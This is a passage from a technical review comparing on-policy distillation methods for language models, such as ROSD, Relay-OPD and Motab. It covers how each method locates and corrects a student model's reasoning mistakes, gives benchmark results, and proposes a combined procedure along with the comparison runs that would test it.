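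About 29% of the high-loss tokens were false alarms of this kind. The cut-off used to classify them is one that three quarters of low-loss tokens also fall below. Limiting the loss on false alarms raised the student's average score over three mathematics competitions only from 47.8% to 48.2%. Limiting the loss on an equal number of tokens where the continuations did diverge lowered the average to 42.1%, so those tokens carried much of the useful signal.

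The full method, TOPD, also uses the teacher's 50 tokens as training targets. It reached 52.2% and took 1.41 times as long to train as ordinary distillation. The gain over ordinary distillation is equivalent to four of the 90 test problems.

TOPD matches the teacher's tokens to positions in the student's text by similarity. A target can therefore be a word that doesn't follow from what the student has just written, which is close to Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling. The search also starts from tokens where the two models disagree, so it would miss a misreading they share. When they disagree, TOPD treats the teacher as correct.

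### Comparing a wrong attempt with a correct one

If two attempts at the crate problem agree up to "Each crate holds" and then one has "12" and the other "15", the mistake is easy to find. Longer attempts usually differ from the first sentence onwards, mostly in harmless ways, so finding the mistake requires judging which difference made the answer wrong.

In reflective on-policy self-distillation (ROSD), a copy of the student's own model makes that judgement. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe the procedure:

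1. The student makes eight attempts at a problem, and the method uses only problems with both correct and wrong attempts.
2. The copy reads a wrong attempt beside the shortest correct one, quotes the first wrong sentence and explains how to fix it.
3. The teacher, another copy of the model, gets the explanation in its prompt instead of a full solution.
4. The loss covers the wrong attempt only from the quoted sentence onwards. If the software can't find the quotation in the attempt, the loss covers everything.

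The researchers were responding to a measurement of ordinary self-distillation. They had Claude Opus 5 mark the first wrong sentence in attempts at 50 questions sampled from each of three science subjects. The average KL per token fell from 0.98 before the mistake to 0.89 in the wrong sentence in biology, from 0.91 to 0.76 in physics, and from 0.91 to 0.85 in materials science. So a teacher given a correct solution diverged less from the student in the wrong sentence than in the correct text before it. These averages could hide a large penalty on a single wrong token, but they are consistent with Maniparambil and colleagues' finding that a reference solution barely changes the teacher's response to a mistake.

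The table gives average accuracy on four science subjects and a tool-use test. The self-distillation baseline is Hübotter and colleagues' method. The last two columns each show results for ROSD with one part removed.

| Student | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation | ROSD | Loss on the whole attempt | Full solution instead of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.86 | 67.02 | 72.83 | 69.73 | 67.56 |
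| Qwen3-8B | 71.99 | 72.50 | 73.45 | 72.34 | 70.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.69 | 50.30 | 53.38 | 52.26 | 51.03 |

Starting the loss at the mistake added 1.1 to 3.1 points, and the explanation added 2.4 to 5.3. Four of the five test sets have fewer than 100 questions, so the smaller gains are uncertain. On subjects the Qwen students hadn't trained on, ROSD scored higher than self-distillation but lower than reinforcement learning in all ten comparisons.

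The only diagnosis that the paper prints in full shows how knowing the answer can distort an explanation. The student has to choose the fitness of a mutated protein from 0.0, 0.008, 0.691 and 1.002, and guesses 0.0 because it is the lowest. The diagnosis correctly identifies the guess and concludes that the answer is 0.008. The stated reason is that such a mutant "can retain low non-zero fitness", but the diagnosis gives no reason to prefer 0.008 to 0.0 apart from the answer key.

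ROSD also trains on everything from the first mistake to the end of the answer, which is the text that is dangerous to train on according to the laundering argument. The explanation may help the teacher penalize that text, but nobody has tested how long this effect lasts.

Tan and Hong's method, SSOPD, also pairs attempts but doesn't locate the mistake. It adds a distillation term to reinforcement learning. The teacher is the student model before training, given the shortest correct attempt in its prompt, and it scores the first 1,024 tokens of the longest wrong attempt. The term's weight is greatest when half of the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

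Training attempts could be up to 16,000 tokens long, so a mistake may come long after the part the teacher scores. The gains over reinforcement learning alone were small: 0.6, 0.3 and 1.6 points for students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation with reference solutions did better for the two smaller students, by 5.1 points for the smallest, but 0.8 points worse for the largest. A student may need to be fairly capable before its own correct attempts are good enough to teach from.

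### Rewriting the whole attempt

In trajectory-refined distillation, Jiang and colleagues skip the search for the error and have the teacher rewrite the student's attempt, fixing mistakes while keeping the overall structure and the correct steps. The student then trains on the rewrite with forward KL. Because every prefix comes from the rewrite, the student can learn a whole correction from the teacher's scores, which it can't do when the prefixes come from its original attempt.

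With this correction method and a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 37.9 on five mathematics tests, compared with 35.8 for ordinary distillation and 37.1 for reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, where the rewriting model was also given the reference solution, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 50.1, compared with 47.2 for ordinary self-distillation and 49.0 for reinforcement learning.

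On AMO-Bench, a set of hard competition problems, the original 8-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts at 23 of the 39 problems. After training on rewrites, it solved 9 of those 23 at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 5 after ordinary self-distillation. The original model didn't get a second set of 16 attempts, and it might have solved a few of these problems by luck, so training may not account for all nine.

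Rewriting doesn't guarantee a correct solution. The 8-billion-parameter student's original attempts at the training problems passed the outcome check 65.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the rewrites. Nearly a fifth of the rewrites were still wrong, even though the rewriting model had the solution, and the student trained on those too.

The rewrites also resembled the student's own text much less than the method's description suggests. Their median length was about 880 tokens, compared with 7,700 for the originals. The teacher's average probability for words such as "Wait" fell from 6–8% on the originals to below 2% on the rewrites. Such text gives the student correct solutions to train on but few examples of recovering from mistakes.

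Staying close to the student's text may matter less than Jiang and colleagues argue. They also trained the students on the reference solutions, which aren't based on the student's text. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 50.0, practically the same as with rewrites. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.7 points higher with rewrites.

Generating the rewrites raised the total time from 5 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours for the 4-billion-parameter student with a separate teacher. But in the 8-billion-parameter self-distillation run, training on shorter texts saved enough time to make up for generating the rewrites.

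Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce the benefit in *Pass the Baton*, where they reran the method with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that wasn't given the solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 30.7 on eight mathematics tests, compared with 41.2 after ordinary distillation. About 19% of the rewrites contained phrases such as "the original solution", which make no sense to a student given only the problem. The rerun used different models, training problems and thinking mode from the original experiments, so the method may just need a better rewriter.

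### Handing over for a few sentences

Xu and colleagues' method, Relay-OPD, intervenes while the student is still writing. It hands over to the teacher when the teacher's most likely next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But" and no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. The teacher writes that word and three short paragraphs, about 70 tokens in all, and then the student takes over again. The attempt ends after the teacher's second turn. The student trains on the full text, including the teacher's parts, without an answer key.

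In their example, a customer spends exactly 50 ringgit on apples at 3, mangoes at 4 and papayas at 5, buys at least one of each, and wants as many fruits as possible. The student's solution starts with 15 apples, which leaves 5 ringgit, and treats that as enough for both a mango and a papaya. At that point, the teacher gives "But" a probability of 74%, while the student ranks "So" above "But". The teacher then writes that the two fruits cost 9 ringgit, and the student continues from there to the correct answer of 15 fruits.

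Before any training, the researchers tested these handovers on 128 problems. The student alone solved them 27.7% of the time. Inserting only the teacher's reflective word at every trigger raised accuracy to 35.0%, and adding three paragraphs raised it to 42.0%. The teacher alone reached 60.6%. The first gain may have little to do with reflection, since replacements at random points did almost as well in Li and colleagues' experiment with the same two models.

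Early handovers seemed to help most. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 34.0% when the software skipped some triggers before each handover, and to 29.5% when it skipped more. But skipping triggers probably also reduced the number of handovers, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

The training results show separately how much the student benefits from the teacher's text and how much it benefits from a shorter attempt. All figures are for the 1.7-billion-parameter student at its best checkpoint.

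| Training text | Average on eight mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| The student's whole attempt | 41.23 |
| The attempt up to the first trigger | 43.48 |
| The first 4,096 tokens of every attempt | 45.47 |
| Up to the first trigger, plus the teacher's correction | 46.25 |
| Two handovers (the standard method) | 46.96 |
| Four handovers | 44.01 |

When the attempt stops at the same place, the teacher's correction adds 2.8 points. But a fixed cut-off, which needs no search for a mistake, gets most of the total gain and scores higher than stopping at the trigger without the correction. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, Relay-OPD scored only 0.6 points higher than the fixed cut-off.

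Relay-OPD can find only the mistakes the teacher reacts to, because the teacher's reaction is its trigger. If the teacher accepts "Each crate holds 15 bottles", the method does nothing. It also has no check that the teacher's 70 tokens are right.

### Going back before the mistake

A teacher that takes over late has to continue from flawed text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Motab, a method that lets the teacher write from an earlier point instead. Motab produces texts for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is a form of imitation rather than on-policy distillation.

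As the student writes, the teacher rates each step by the typical probability it gives to the step's tokens. A step is unsafe if its rating falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is unsure what should come next. The software then looks back for the step where the rating fell most sharply. Suppose five steps have these ratings, and the threshold is 0.30 throughout:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
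|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rating | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Change from the previous step | | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Step five triggers the search, and step three has the sharpest fall, so the teacher continues from the end of step two. The training text is all five student steps, a word such as "However", and then the teacher's continuation. In the crate problem, it might read "Each crate holds 15 bottles. 4 × 15 = 60. However, each crate holds 12 bottles. 4 × 12 = 48."

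This gives the student an example of recovering from its own mistake without including the flawed steps in the teacher's input. But without those steps, the teacher's text can't explain what was wrong. The published loss also trains the student to imitate every one of its own steps that stays above the threshold. In the example, those include steps three and four, so training would make the suspected mistake more likely while also teaching the correction.

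With Motab and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 34.2% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt. The best version of a competing method, which replaces the student's steps while the student is writing, reached 27.5%. Motab's score fell to 30.8% without backtracking and to 32.1% when the flawed steps were left out of the text. Backtracking and keeping the flawed steps therefore both seem to help, though one percentage point on this test is less than a third of a problem.

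In a separate comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with Motab scored 33.8% on AIME 2024, 31.7% on AIME 2025, and 79.0% on MATH-500. With on-policy distillation, it scored 32.9%, 30.4%, and 79.2%. Accuracy was similar, but Motab took fewer resources to train.

### What the student trains on after the mistake

| Method | Are the flawed steps still in the student's context? | What the student trains on from there |
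|---|---|---|
| ROSD | Yes | Its own flawed text, scored by a teacher with an explanation |
| SSOPD | Yes, if the mistake comes early enough | Its own text up to 1,024 tokens, scored by a teacher with a correct attempt |
| Trajectory-refined distillation | No, if the rewrite succeeds | The teacher's rewritten solution |
| Relay-OPD | Yes | About 70 teacher tokens, then its own text |
| Motab | Yes | A teacher solution that starts from an earlier point |
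| TOPD | Yes | Its own text, with the teacher's next 50 tokens as extra targets |

Methods that show the student corrected text can teach it more than the first word of a correction, but they train it on text it didn't write, which brings back some exposure bias. Relay-OPD lost accuracy with four handovers, which suggests that this bias does harm, but the good results with reference solutions suggest that the harm isn't always large.

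### A proposed combination

The procedure proposed below combines the search by continuation with a short correction that has passed an outcome check. None of these papers tests the procedure as a whole.

1. The student makes several attempts at a problem, and the outcome check marks them.
2. On correct attempts, the student trains on the teacher's token scores as usual.
3. On a failed attempt, bisection finds the last prefix from which the teacher usually succeeds.
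4. The student trains on the teacher's scores up to that point.
5. From there, it trains on the first 100 tokens or so of a teacher continuation that reached the correct answer.
6. Training discards the rest of the failed attempt.

In the eight-step example, the search has already produced 14 correct continuations from the end of step three, so the correction can use these without generating more. If the student made its first error before that point, each of these continuations must have corrected the error or worked around it, and so shows the student how to recover.

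The procedure keeps the early scores that ROSD discards. ROSD's teacher has an explanation based on a correct attempt, so it may penalise a sound alternative. An outside teacher without the solution doesn't have this bias, and the results with fixed cut-offs suggest that its early scores are its most useful ones. These early scores can still reinforce an early misreading that the teacher sometimes recovers from. A process label on the kept part would help in such cases.

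The search takes much more computation than ordinary distillation. If the attempt and the teacher's solutions are each about 2,000 tokens long, the teacher has to generate about 60,000 tokens across the 48 continuations, one token at a time within each. In ordinary distillation, it only scores 2,000 existing tokens in a single pass. Using four continuations per prefix would reduce the total to 15,000 tokens, and a lab could also search only a sample of the failed attempts.

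When the search doesn't clearly show where the mistake is, it is safer to cut one step earlier. Cutting too early loses some useful feedback on sound text, but cutting too late trains the student on flawed text, with whatever scores the teacher gives it. If the teacher can't solve the problem, the search finds nothing, and locating the mistake takes a process label or a correct attempt for comparison.

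A correction that works for the teacher may not work for the student. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the student often failed even after 128 teacher tokens. A stricter version would let the student continue after the correction and keep the correction only if the student sometimes succeeds. This would also limit how far the training text moves from what the student can write, but it would require generating still more text.

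Seven comparison runs would show which parts are worth keeping.

| Comparison run | What the full procedure's advantage over it would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation on whole attempts | Whether the procedure helps at all |
| The same cut-off for every failed attempt, no correction | Whether it beats the simplest alternative |
| The full procedure with cut-offs shuffled between failed attempts | Whether the location matters |
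| A cut at the located point, no correction | What the correction adds |
| A correction that nobody has checked | What the outcome check adds |
| The full procedure plus the scores on the discarded remainder | Whether the remainder does harm |
| Reinforcement learning from the outcome check | Whether the computation would do more good there |

In the shuffled run, the teacher would have to write new corrections from the shuffled points, and those corrections would have to pass the check. All runs should use the same student, teacher, problems and total computation, including the search. The researchers should measure accuracy on several hundred new problems, as well as how likely the trained student is to repeat each marked mistake and to correct it afterwards. If shuffled cut-offs do as well as located ones, the search isn't worth the computation, and a fixed cut-off would be the better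 choice.
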